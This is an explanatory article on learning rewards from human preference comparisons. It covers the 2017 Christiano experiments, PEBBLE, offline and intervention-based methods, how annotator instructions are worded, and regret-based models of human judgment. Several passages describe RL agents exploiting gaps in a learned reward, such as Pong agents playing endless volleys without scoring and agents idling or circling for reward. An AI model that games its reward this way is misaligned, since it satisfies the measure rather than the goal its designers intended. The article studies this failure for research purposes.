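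With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, even though the labels were generated only from that reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model gives some reward to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier.

The seven Atari games were harder. The human-trained agents learned from 5,500 labels per game, and the results varied widely.

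| Game | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 synthetic labels matched it or came close |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Synthetic labels came close in the end, but more slowly; with human labels, the Qbert agent never beat the first level |
| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Synthetic labels never matched it, though the agents improved substantially |
| Enduro | Human labels did better than the true reward |

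In the racing game Enduro, an agent that moves at random rarely passes another car, so the true reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. The annotators tended to reward any progress towards passing a car.

The results from human labels are less certain than the others. Each human-labelled curve shows a single run, whereas the other curves average five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs with the same settings, so a small gap between a human curve and a synthetic one may be due to chance. The labels for Reacher and Cheetah also came from one of the researchers rather than from contractors.

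The researchers also supplied the labels for behaviours that had no benchmark reward. The Hopper learned to land upright and flip again from the 900 backflip comparisons. The Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300, though changes in the background confused it. Since these goals have no true reward, the evidence is a set of videos, and the people who made the comparisons also judged the results.

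An Atari run cost about $25 in computing. Five thousand labels took roughly five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Halving the number of labels would save about $18, and the researchers thought further reductions were already bringing diminishing returns.

### Taking the system apart

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by changing one design choice at a time and retraining with synthetic labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Selecting pairs at random or using exact scores gave mixed results. Single-step clips, which they tried only on the robot tasks, did much worse.

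They also trained agents with one reward model instead of three, and without the penalty on large network weights. They plotted these results but did not discuss them. The single model had to learn from randomly chosen pairs, because choosing pairs by disagreement requires more than one model, so the fair comparison is with an ensemble that also learned from random pairs. The synthetic labels contained no mistakes, so these tests can't show how much the ensemble or the penalty helps when annotators make errors.

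### Endless rallies in Pong

The most instructive change was to collect all the labels at the start of training. The Atari agents had 5,000 labels instead of 5,500, but that difference is probably too small to explain the results.

In Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Some of the agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They played extremely long volleys, repeating the same sequence of events over and over.

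The labels themselves were correct, because a program had computed them from the true reward. The problem was that they covered too little of the game. The researchers do not trace the failure step by step, but it probably went like this:

1. An untrained policy moves its paddle at random and misses most balls. Many early pairs therefore show a lost point in one clip and no lost point in the other.
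2. The reward model learns from these pairs that missing the ball is bad. The agent hardly ever scores, so few labels show that scoring is good.
3. The policy learns to return the ball reliably. It now spends its time in long volleys, which the early clips hardly showed.
4. The reward model has never learned to prefer a winning shot to another safe return. A volley avoids the penalty it did learn, so the policy has little reason to play differently.

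More generally, the early labels make the reward model accurate for the situations that the first policy visits, but training uses it to score the situations that later policies visit. If d₀ describes how often the first policy reaches each combination of observation and action, and d with subscript π does the same for policy π, the labels test the reward model on d₀, while the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim d_\pi}\left[\hat r(o,a)\right]$$

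As the policy improves, its behaviour moves away from the behaviour in the labelled clips. The reward model then represents only part of the true reward, and an agent that maximises this part may behave bizarrely. Labelling another thousand clips from the same early period would help little, because they would mostly show the same missed balls.

Labels collected during training can correct the problem. Once the agent plays long volleys, clips of them enter the pool, and an annotator may compare one with a clip in which the agent happens to score. The annotator prefers the clip with the point, so the next version of the reward model rewards scoring. This works only if the agent sometimes scores by accident, because otherwise every pair shows two volleys and the annotator judges them equal.

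### PEBBLE and the reuse of old experience

Policy gradient methods handle a changing reward by continually collecting new experience, which is wasteful. Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE in 2021 to make better use of both experience and labels. It stores all the agent's experience and, whenever the reward model changes, recalculates the reward for every stored step. The agent can then reuse old experience many times without learning from outdated rewards.

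PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before anyone answers a question. Clips of an untrained robot are hard to judge and teach the reward model little, so PEBBLE's agent first spends 10,000 steps seeking out unfamiliar situations, with the reward

$$r=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

where s is the current situation and s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th most similar one in its memory. The further the agent gets from anything it has already seen, the more reward it earns. When the annotator arrives, the clips show a wider range of movements.

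With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE taught three simulated robots to walk or run as well as the same algorithm did with the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer policy gradient algorithm, but even with up to 2,100 labels, it performed worse than that algorithm did with the true reward. Each result was an average of ten runs. On the four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards greatly improved performance, and early exploration improved it further.

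With human answers, PEBBLE needed 50 comparisons to teach the Hopper a backflip, compared with 900 in 2017. Neither team measured the quality of its flips, so they may not have been equally good. In both cases, the researchers gave the answers themselves. The PEBBLE team also used 200 comparisons to get a two-legged robot to walk on both legs, after it had earned the maximum benchmark score by walking on one.

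### Online methods since PEBBLE

PEBBLE is an online method: the agent keeps acting and the annotator keeps answering during training. UBP2, a 2026 system by Nabail and colleagues, extends PEBBLE's early exploration. It learns to predict what will happen after each action, simulates several possible futures, and chooses one that combines a high predicted reward with high uncertainty. The 2017 system could only choose among clips the agent had already produced, whereas UBP2 steers the agent towards behaviour worth asking about. Once the label budget runs out, the agent stops planning in this way and follows its learned policy.

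On ten robot-arm tasks with synthetic labels, UBP2 succeeded 76% of the time, averaged over the whole of training. Two earlier online methods, RUNE and MRN, averaged 61% and 62%. Both did slightly better than UBP2 at pressing a button on a coffee machine, and UBP2 succeeded only 30% of the time on a hammering task. Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward, while keeping the other uncertainty bonuses, lowered UBP2's average by less than one percentage point, so much of the gain came from other parts of the system.

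Some questions take annotators longer to answer than others, so the number of labels can be a misleading measure of their work. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) therefore compares methods by minutes of human time. A comparison took longer than one of the "sparse labels" used by an alternative method, but after 20 minutes of feedback, the agents trained on comparisons performed considerably better. Comparisons alone had no obvious effect on safety. After 40 minutes, the only method that stood out on the safety measure was one that also collected people's justifications.

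Independent annotators are also still scarce. In the human experiment in *LEMUR* (2026), two people each taught a Cheetah robot a different running style with 200 comparisons, in less than half an hour. Both were on the research team and knew the task and the method.

### Learning from fixed recordings

Online training requires an annotator to be available throughout. *SPLC* (2026), a paper on robots that move through crowds, attributes the growing interest in offline methods to the burden of this constant questioning. Offline methods learn from a fixed set of recordings and usually a fixed set of labels. Some researchers go further and replace the annotators with pretrained models, as *MAPL* (2026) does for walking robots.

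Offline methods differ from the Pong experiment in two ways, so the Pong result does not rule them out. First, a fixed dataset can include competent behaviour, whereas the 2017 labels described an untrained policy. Second, the Pong agent could leave the situations covered by its labels, whereas offline algorithms discourage this. As *LEASE* (2024) explains, they either keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour or lower the estimated value of anything unfamiliar. This makes it harder for the agent to exploit gaps in the reward model, but it also limits how far the agent can improve on the recordings.

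Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, moved most of the learning to a stage that needs neither rewards nor labels. Their method, FB-PbRL, first uses recordings to learn which situations tend to follow from which actions. This stage produces a list of features for every situation and a policy that can pursue many different goals, depending on a vector z of a few hundred numbers that describes the goal. The comparisons then only have to identify the right z. If b(σ) is the average of the features over a clip, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers clip 1 is roughly

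$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{e^{z\cdot b(\sigma^1)}}{e^{z\cdot b(\sigma^1)}+e^{z\cdot b(\sigma^2)}}$$

Yang and colleagues describe this as doing without a reward model. Under their assumptions, it is also the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that is a weighted sum of features the system has already learned. Fitting a few hundred weights takes far fewer labels than training a whole network. The full method also uses the labels to adjust the features.

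The researchers tested FB-PbRL on 16 simulated tasks, with 2,000 synthetic comparisons per task. The recordings came from an agent that had explored without a task. The table shows average scores out of 1,000 for each robot over four tasks.

| Robot | Best earlier offline method | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 847 |
| Point mass (moving a dot to a corner) | 338 | 571 |

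Cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered scores on the four Quadruped tasks by only about 10%. But labels cannot make up for experience missing from the recordings. FB-PbRL scored 927 when the dot had to reach the top left corner and 6 when it had to reach the bottom right. The researchers attribute this gap mainly to the recordings' uneven coverage of the area.

Aimless recordings are also especially hard for the older methods. Results were closer on three robot-hand and robot-arm datasets with human labels: FB-PbRL scored 70 against 76 for an earlier method on one dataset, 89 against 75 on another, and 71 against 70 on the third. Other offline work also suggests human labels can be good enough. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), switching from synthetic to human labels lowered the average score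 only from 78.6 to 75.5.

None of these experiments compares the best online and offline methods on the same tasks with the same human effort. For language models, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which online learning often gave better results, although the paper defends further work on offline methods.

### Turning interventions into comparisons

Another way to reduce labeling is to infer preferences from people's actions. If a person watching a self-driving car grabs the wheel, they evidently prefer their own steering to the car's. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, used this idea to train a simulated car in heavy traffic.

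Once a second, their system draws the path the car would follow if it kept repeating its current action. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over with a game controller. The system records that the person preferred their own action to the car's, both in the current situation and in the next few predicted ones. One intervention therefore produces several comparisons, including some for dangerous situations the car never enters. The policy learns directly from these comparisons, without a reward model, and also copies the person's recorded actions.

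Most of these comparisons are guesses, because the person only chose an action for the current moment. Cai and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the person's performance and the agent's is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}$$

Here ε measures the policy's error in fitting the comparisons, and δ_pref measures how much the guessed comparisons differ from what the person would have done. δ_dist measures the mismatch between the situations in the data and those the agent visits, which also caused the Pong volleys. Extending each intervention further into the future covers more situations but makes the guesses less reliable. In the driving task, the best compromise was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

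After 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them steered by a real person, the agent reached its destination in 76% of test drives. The whole experiment took 12 minutes. The best competing method reached 46% and needed 4,900 steps of human steering. The human driver succeeded 95% of the time. In tests where a trained network replaced the person, removing the comparisons and keeping only the copying cut the success rate from 81% to 42%, so the guessed labels helped.

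Cai and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and assumed that the person always knows the best correction. Related methods have since trained physical robots. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats interventions as preference signals in three tasks for a robot arm. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a 24.5% higher average success rate on five tasks, using pairs of the human's action and the action the policy would have chosen. All of these methods need a person who can take over the controls, which is possible with a car or a robot arm but not with a Hopper doing a backflip.

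## What annotators are told to judge

For the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions, one for the robots and one for the Atari games, and published both in full. Each set has a few general rules and a short guide to every task. The contractors had little guidance beyond these few hundred words.

### The 2017 rules

Annotators had to pick the clip in which "better things happen". What counted as better depended on the task.

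| Task | What counted as better |
|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker | The robot's centre moves right; height breaks ties |
| Swimmer, Cheetah | The robot moves right as fast as possible |
| Ant | The robot stands upright; speed to the right breaks ties |
| Reacher | A green dot on the robot arm stays as close as possible to a red dot |
| Pendulum | The pendulum points roughly up |
| Double pendulum | Both pendulums point roughly up, and the cart stays near the middle of its track |
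| BeamRider, SpaceInvaders | The ship shoots enemies and avoids their shots |
| Breakout | The paddle hits the ball, blocks break, and the ball stays in play |
| Enduro | The car passes other cars and lets none pass |
| Pong | The ball gets past the opponent's paddle and not past the agent's |
| Qbert | Blocks change colour, and the player avoids enemies and stays on the blocks |
| Seaquest | The submarine shoots fish and enemies, picks up divers, keeps its air supply and avoids hits |

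Most of these criteria in the games are events, such as a hit or a lost ball, but several of the robot criteria are positions. An annotator who follows the guide may therefore give a Hopper credit for being high up, even if it was already in mid-air when the clip began and did nothing during the clip to get there.

For four of the games, the guide called scoring "good" and losing a life "very bad". A label cannot record how bad a clip is, but the wording matters when one clip contains both events. Suppose a ship destroys an enemy and is then destroyed in one clip, while nothing happens in the other. An annotator who follows the guide will choose the uneventful clip. From such labels, the reward model learns to penalize losing a ship more than it rewards destroying an enemy.

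The researchers also told annotators to judge only what they "actually witness" in the clip. A Hopper that has moved further right than the other robot wins, even if it is leaning so far forward that it is bound to fall just after the clip ends. Annotators can mark it down for the fall in a later clip that shows it.

Atari annotators also had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, for example whether it had more lives left or had reached a later level. Without this rule, an annotator might prefer any clip from the second level to any clip from the first. The reward model could then learn to reward the look of the second level, and an agent could collect that reward by idling there.

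A separate note covered clips that begin after the agent has died. Annotators were to treat these as average play, but if a clip showed the death, or might contain even one frame of it, they were to count it as definitely bad. This penalizes the moment of dying rather than the empty screen that follows. However, what counts as average changes as typical play improves during training, and two annotators could have different ideas of it.

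Annotators had to play a game for five minutes before labelling it, because short clips often don't show the game's aim. Someone who has never played Qbert, for example, may not realise that the aim is to change the colour of the blocks. Playing also teaches people where a situation is likely to lead, which makes it harder to judge only what the clip shows. Annotators for the robot tasks did not practise first.

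Annotators were to answer "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. The Atari instructions also told them to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. The system discards "can't tell" answers, so each one wastes the annotator's time. Because people give these answers in situations they find confusing, the reward model gets the fewest labels there.

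In the pendulum task, a specific rule let annotators judge some pairs they might otherwise have marked "can't tell". The researchers warned them to expect many ties between fallen pendulums, and many "can't tell" answers when a pendulum had left the screen. But annotators were to prefer a pendulum that was visible and still up to one that was off screen. The reward model receives positions from the simulator, so it can learn from these labels that leaving the screen is bad. If annotators had answered "can't tell" whenever a pendulum was off screen, the model would have had no labels for those positions.

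### Two goals for one game

The instructions for the racing game Enduro describe two goals. In the ordinary task, annotators were to favour passing as many cars as possible without being overtaken. In "even mode", they were to penalise both passing and being passed, because the car was supposed to stay level with the others.

Suppose one clip shows the agent passing two cars and the other shows it driving alongside one car. An annotator would prefer the first clip in the ordinary task but the second in even mode. The researchers trained the even-mode agent with the same settings as in their other experiments, so its different behaviour came from the labels.

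The even-mode guide also said an empty road was "OK too". An annotator who follows it has little reason to prefer a car keeping pace with another over a car driving alone. If the agent had found a way to keep the road empty, it could have satisfied the guide without driving level with another car.

The even-mode result shows that nothing in the reward model or the learning algorithm ties them to the game's usual goal. It is not a controlled test of wording, though. Even mode appears in the contractors' instructions, but the researchers gave its labels themselves and knew what they meant by "even", so the result does not show how strangers would have applied the instruction.

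### How wording can shape a reward

For the Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, "as close as possible" doesn't settle whether it is better to be very close for half the clip and then far away, or to stay at an intermediate distance throughout. The researchers instructed annotators to prefer the intermediate distance.

Suppose the dot in one clip is at distance 0 for the first half and distance 2 for the second, while in the other clip it stays at distance 1. If each half counts as one step, each clip's total reward depends on how the reward falls with distance d.

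| Reward per step | 0, then 2 | 1 throughout | Better clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| −d | −2 | −2 | Tie |
| −d² | −4 | −2 | 1 throughout |
| −√d | −1.41 | −2 | 0, then 2 |

All three formulas reward being close, but only −d² agrees with the instruction. In general, if f(d) is the reward at distance d, the instruction requires

$$f\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)>\frac{f(a)+f(b)}{2}$$

for any two different distances a and b. Each further unit of distance must cost more than the one before.

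This assumes that "intermediate" means halfway. With −d², the steady clip scores higher only if its distance is below about 1.41. At a steady 1.5, its total is −4.5, which is lower than the total for the clip where the arm is near and then far. An annotator who takes the sentence literally would prefer any steady distance below 2, even 1.99. No reward that changes smoothly with distance can match that preference and still favour being close, because a clip spent at 1.99 would score almost as low as one spent entirely at 2.

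Christiano and colleagues describe the benchmark's own rewards only in general terms, as linear functions of distances, positions and velocities, but also as quadratic functions of the features. If the reward is linear in distance, the two clips would tie, and labels that follow the instruction would teach the arm a slightly different task from the one used to evaluate it. A reward based on squared distance, which is quadratic in the coordinates, would agree with the instruction. In either case, the researcher who labelled the Reacher clips knew which of the two to prefer, which the word "close" alone does not settle.

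In the double-pendulum guide, annotators were similarly told that being high for a while and low for a while is worse than being in between the whole time. But they were also told that the cart should try to swing fallen pendulums back up. These instructions conflict because a successful swing starts low and ends high. The order of high and low doesn't matter under the first instruction, or in a sum of rewards. Following the second means giving credit for an attempt whose benefit may come only after the clip.

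### Which clip is more helpful?

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a platform for collecting human feedback and used it to label recordings from 30 tasks. The annotators were about 100 crowd workers who had never done research in reinforcement learning or robotics. They were asked which clip is "more helpful for achieving the goal of the agent", rather than in which clip better things happen. An event can help the agent reach its goal without being good in itself, so this wording encourages annotators to consider what happens after the clip.

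The detailed rules often require annotators to consider what will happen after the clip ends. For the Walker, a robot that is "about to fall" should rank below one that is walking normally, even if the first has travelled further. An annotator who followed the 2017 rules would ignore the coming fall and choose the robot that had moved further right.

Some rules also give credit for a good starting position. If two simulated ants are both making progress through a maze, the annotator chooses the one closer to the end, even if it started closer and the other covered more ground. Similarly, the annotator prefers a clip in which a nail is already fully hammered in to one in which the robot hand is still hammering well. These labels teach the reward model that a fully hammered nail is valuable, but not which movements are good.

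Small differences in the game instructions can reverse a label. For Qbert, Yuan and colleagues told annotators to prefer the clip with more points. A clip in which the player changes two blocks and then jumps to its death therefore beats one in which it changes one block and survives. Under the 2017 guide, the death was "very bad", so annotators would probably prefer the clip in which the player survives.

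Yuan and colleagues describe the goal of the Hopper, Walker and Cheetah tasks as moving right "while minimizing energy costs". The rules that follow do not explain how to judge energy, and annotators cannot see the torques.

Crowd workers could answer each comparison with "left", "right" or "equal". They could choose "equal" when they couldn't decide, and the system stores that answer as a tie. Without a "can't tell" option, confused annotators add false ties to the data.

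Yuan and colleagues also gave annotators more help. They required annotators to play each Atari game for at least ten minutes and, for every task, showed them five comparisons that the researchers had answered and explained. A worked example can convey a boundary that is hard to put into words, such as how far a robot must lean before it counts as about to fall. On a driving task, annotators who had seen such examples agreed with the researchers' labels more often. The researchers also checked labels as they came in and rewrote the task descriptions where they saw problems.

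### Partial return and regret

The Bradley–Terry formula from 2017 adds up the rewards within each clip and uses nothing else. This sum is the clip's partial return:

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}r_t$$

It fits annotators who follow the 2017 rules exactly, counting what happens in the clip and ignoring what came before and what comes next.

Knox and colleagues doubted that people judge clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. In one of their examples, two clips show a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's reward, so the first has the higher partial return, but they expected most people to prefer the second.

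They proposed that people respond to regret, which measures how good the decisions in a clip are. Let V\*(s) be the highest total reward that an agent can expect from situation s. Let Q\*(s, a) be the highest total it can expect if it first takes action a. The difference between them is what the agent gives up by taking that action, and a clip's regret is the sum of these differences:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

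A clip made up entirely of best actions has a regret of zero. Any mistake makes the regret positive.

A third measure is the change in expected return, which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat separately from regret. It adds the value of the situation at the end of the clip and subtracts the value of the situation at the start:

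$$\Delta(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}r_t+V^*(s_k)-V^*(s_0)$$

If every action has only one possible outcome, the change in expected return equals negative regret. Either quantity can replace the summed rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula for predicting an annotator's answer.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 point for each coin it drives over, and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. It starts six moves away, with no coins on the route, so the best possible return is 50 − 6 = 44. In one clip, the van makes three moves towards the destination, and in the other it makes three moves away and drives over a coin on the third.

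| | Towards the destination | Away from it, over a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Best return from the start | 44 | 44 |
| Best return from the end | 47 | 41 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −5 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

The van that drives away is better when judged by partial return, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that an annotator will choose it with probability 0.731. The van that drives towards its destination is better when judged by regret, with a predicted probability of 0.993.

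Regret and change in expected return can rank clips differently when luck is involved. In the earlier choice between a safe action worth 0 and an even chance of winning 9 or losing 10, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average. If the agent gambles and wins, the clip's partial return and its change in expected return are both 9, higher than for the safe choice. Its regret is 0.5, compared with 0 for the safe choice, because gambling was a mistake even though the agent won. Whether people choose the safe clip or the winning gamble therefore depends on whether they judge the decision or the outcome.

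All three measures give the same answer if outcomes are certain, both clips start in the same situation, and both run to the end of the episode. Comparisons of whole trajectories can come close to meeting these conditions, but comparisons of short clips that start in different situations and stop partway do not.

### How people judged the delivery van

To find out which measure people follow, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They first learned the rules of a delivery game by driving the van themselves, with rewards explained as dollars gained or lost. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips from a map of ten by ten squares. Besides coins and roadblocks, the map had sheep, and hitting one cost $50 and ended the episode.

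The researchers excluded 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 50 people and 1,812 answers. On answers held out from the fitting, always predicting 50% gave a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model.

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, but neither predicted them well. Regret's loss of 0.57 means that the formula typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Ties are one reason the losses are high, because a tie has a loss of at least 0.69 however good the measure is. The researchers had also picked many pairs on which regret and partial return disagree, so these figures do not show how much the choice of measure would matter for ordinary training clips.

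A second analysis compared pairs of clips that had the same difference in partial return. People tended to choose the clip in which the van's position improved more, with rank correlations of about 0.3. This is direct evidence that they considered the start and end of the clip and did not just add up the rewards.

Knox and colleagues then fitted reward functions to the human answers. With about 180 or more answers, partial return and regret both always led to near-optimal driving, although regret usually did slightly better. With about 18 to 90 answers, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return. The researchers had collected about a fifth of the answers solely to help partial return. Without those answers, partial return produced policies worse than driving at random.

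The participants had learned to maximise the van's earnings over a whole delivery, which favoured regret by giving them a reason to look beyond three moves. But regret also assumes that people can recognise the best action, and the researchers deliberately designed a map that made this difficult. They did not compare different instructions, so the results do not show how the same people would have answered if told to ignore everything outside the clip.

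### Using advantage as a reward

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that training with summed rewards has worked so well. Knox and colleagues offered an explanation in their 2023 sequel. The advantage of an action is

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for all others. A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its actions' advantages. The Bradley–Terry formula works the same way whether it sums rewards or advantages, so if annotators judge by regret, the "reward model" learns to estimate advantages.

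In the delivery example, each of the three moves towards the destination has a true reward of −1 and an advantage of 0. The three moves away have true rewards of −1, −1 and 0, but their advantages are −2, −2 and −1.

An agent that uses exact advantages as its reward will still learn the best policy. Its highest possible total is zero, which it gets by always choosing the best action, and every mistake lowers the total immediately. With the true reward, a wrong turn may not affect the total until much later, when the van arrives late. In simulations on 100 small maps, a standard learning algorithm improved faster with advantages estimated from 100,000 synthetic labels than with the true reward.

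But the estimates are never exact, and errors can cause the bias described earlier, in which the agent prolongs an episode by driving in circles or ends it too soon.

Knox and colleagues compared this approach with choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage, which needs no further training. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the better approach was the one the researchers had predicted from whether driving in a circle gained reward and whether the task was supposed to end. The tests used only synthetic labels based on regret.

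Another drawback doesn't depend on estimation errors. If a road closes, the cost of a move and the payment for a delivery stay the same, but the best route may change. The old advantages would then penalise the detour the van now needs.

### Does a clip-only instruction close the gap?

Telling annotators to judge only what they see is meant to make their answers fit the formula. It should work best when good behaviour earns reward immediately. The Cheetah's goal is to run fast to the right, which is visible in the clip, so ranking clips by partial return or by regret will usually give the same result.

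The instruction may not change how people judge. Christiano and colleagues did not test whether their annotators followed it. Knox and colleagues believe that training and interface design can influence people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found that changing only the question moved answers towards the intended measure in some settings but not others.

Annotators who fully obeyed the instructions would also give less informative labels, because they could not consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. In chess or football, nearly all clips end before the result is decided. If only the result counts, both clips have the same partial return, and these annotators would have to call almost every pair a tie.

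Something similar happened in Enduro, where human labels did better than the true reward because annotators also rewarded progress towards passing a car, although the guide mentioned only passing. The progress was visible in the clip, but most of its value lay in the passes it might lead to.

Yuan and colleagues' results also suggest that looking ahead can help, or at least that it does little harm. They trained some agents on labels from crowd workers and others on labels that a program computed from the benchmark's reward. In Breakout, agents trained on the crowd's labels scored 33.5 on average, compared with 3.0 for those trained on the program's. In Qbert, the scores were about 11,300 and 8,200. There was almost no difference in the other three games, or in the average over nine Hopper, Walker and Cheetah datasets with the simplest reward model and the most reliable learning algorithm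 (73.3 for the crowd and 73.7 for the program). Yuan and colleagues suggest that the program's labels are short-sighted, while people take a broader view. But each result is an average of only three runs, and the crowd's answers may have differed from the program's for other reasons.

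## Experiments that change the question, the training or the display

If people's answers do not fit the formula behind a reward model, researchers can change the formula, as Preference Transformer and contrastive preference learning do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change the answers instead. They varied what people saw, what they were taught and which question they answered, to change how people turn their goals into answers without changing the goals.

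### The delivery game and the two tests

The experiments used the delivery game from Knox and colleagues' study, where a run ends when the van reaches its destination or hits a sheep. Most moves subtract 1 point from the score, but a move on brick subtracts 2 and a roadblock subtracts 1 more.

Participants again learned the rewards by driving the van. Because everyone was taught the same rewards, the researchers could calculate every clip's partial return (the rewards within the clip) and regret (how far its decisions fell short of the best ones), then check which of the two the answers followed. Both measures depend on the annotator's own rewards, so this check would be impossible in a real project, where the annotators would supply the goal and nobody would have it as a formula. The learning algorithm received only the answers.

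The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group with some change meant to favour one measure, then ran two tests.

The researchers first tested whether the labels fitted the intended measure better. They put the true rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and calculated the loss on each group's labels. Because they didn't know how noisy people's answers would be, they multiplied the rewards by whichever constant gave the lowest loss. They also counted how often people's answers matched the intended measure, with no allowance for noise.

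The second test was whether the labels produced better driving. The researchers divided each group's labels into batches of equal size, fitted a reward function to each batch and calculated the best policy for it. They then scored that policy by the true reward:

$$\text{score}=\frac{V_\pi-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{random}}}$$

The V terms are the average returns of the learned policy, random driving and the best possible driving. The researchers counted a score above 0.9 as near-optimal. They compared how often each group's batches reached that level by looking at plotted curves, but did not run a statistical test.

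The table shows the results of all five experiments. "Match" is the share of answers that agreed with the intended measure, and "significant" refers to the loss.

| What changed | Intended measure | People (changed / control) | Match, control | Match, changed | Significant | Near-optimal more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes | Yes |
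| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes | No, less often |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No | Yes |
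| Question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No | Yes |
| Question, random outcomes | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No | Mixed |

In the first four experiments, the control group's answers matched regret more often than they matched partial return. People who receive no guidance apparently already look beyond the clip, which leaves less room to push them towards regret.

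The significance tests treat every label as independent, although each person gave up to 50. In a group of ten, one person with an unusual way of judging affects a tenth of the data, so the p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are.

### Showing people the numbers

In the first experiment, some participants saw each clip's partial return, labeled "score". Others saw its regret, labeled "opportunity cost", along with the two totals used to calculate it. For the two vans in the earlier example, the first group would have seen scores of −3 and −2, and the second would have seen opportunity costs of 0 and 5. The control group saw only the clips. Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers.

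Both displays strongly affected the answers. All three groups had already seen these numbers while learning the game, so the difference came from seeing them while answering.

The size of the effect is less certain because the groups judged different mixes of clips. The researchers had chosen one clip that ended early, at the destination or a sheep, in 46% of the partial return group's pairs and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the control group's. Such pairs may be easier to judge, which would raise the match for the first two groups. The researchers also lost the data from the people they had excluded, so they don't know how many there were.

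Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present the display as a test of how much people's answers can change. It is not a practical tool, because calculating the numbers it shows requires the true reward, and nobody needs the labels once the reward is known. Other displays can help without a known reward, as the white lines did for OpenAI's grasping robot.

### Training people to use a measure

The second experiment taught people a measure and then stopped showing them the numbers. The partial return group learned to calculate a van's "score so far" and practised on three clips with feedback. They then compared six pairs of clips in their own way. Next, the researchers told them to choose the clip with the higher score and showed them a worked example. After six more pairs with feedback, they learned what to avoid, such as choosing a van because it looked likely to do better later. They then practised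 on a final six pairs.

The regret group took the same course, but with the "biggest possible final score", the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. If outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same place, as they did here, the clip with the higher total is also the one with the lower regret.

Each group then labelled the same 500 pairs, 50 per person, without feedback. Judging by the pay rates, a session with this training took about 30 minutes, twice as long as one without it.

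Training moved people's answers towards the measure they had learned, and each group's labels fitted its own measure best. A better understanding of the game could not by itself explain this, because it would have made the labels fit both measures better.

However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of training, because the groups also answered different questions. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group was asked "which path has the highest score so far?", and the regret group was asked a similar question about the final score. The last two questions require a calculation, so some of the effect may come from the wording.

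The groups may also have differed in other ways. The researchers replaced anyone who did badly on a test of the rules or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. They excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

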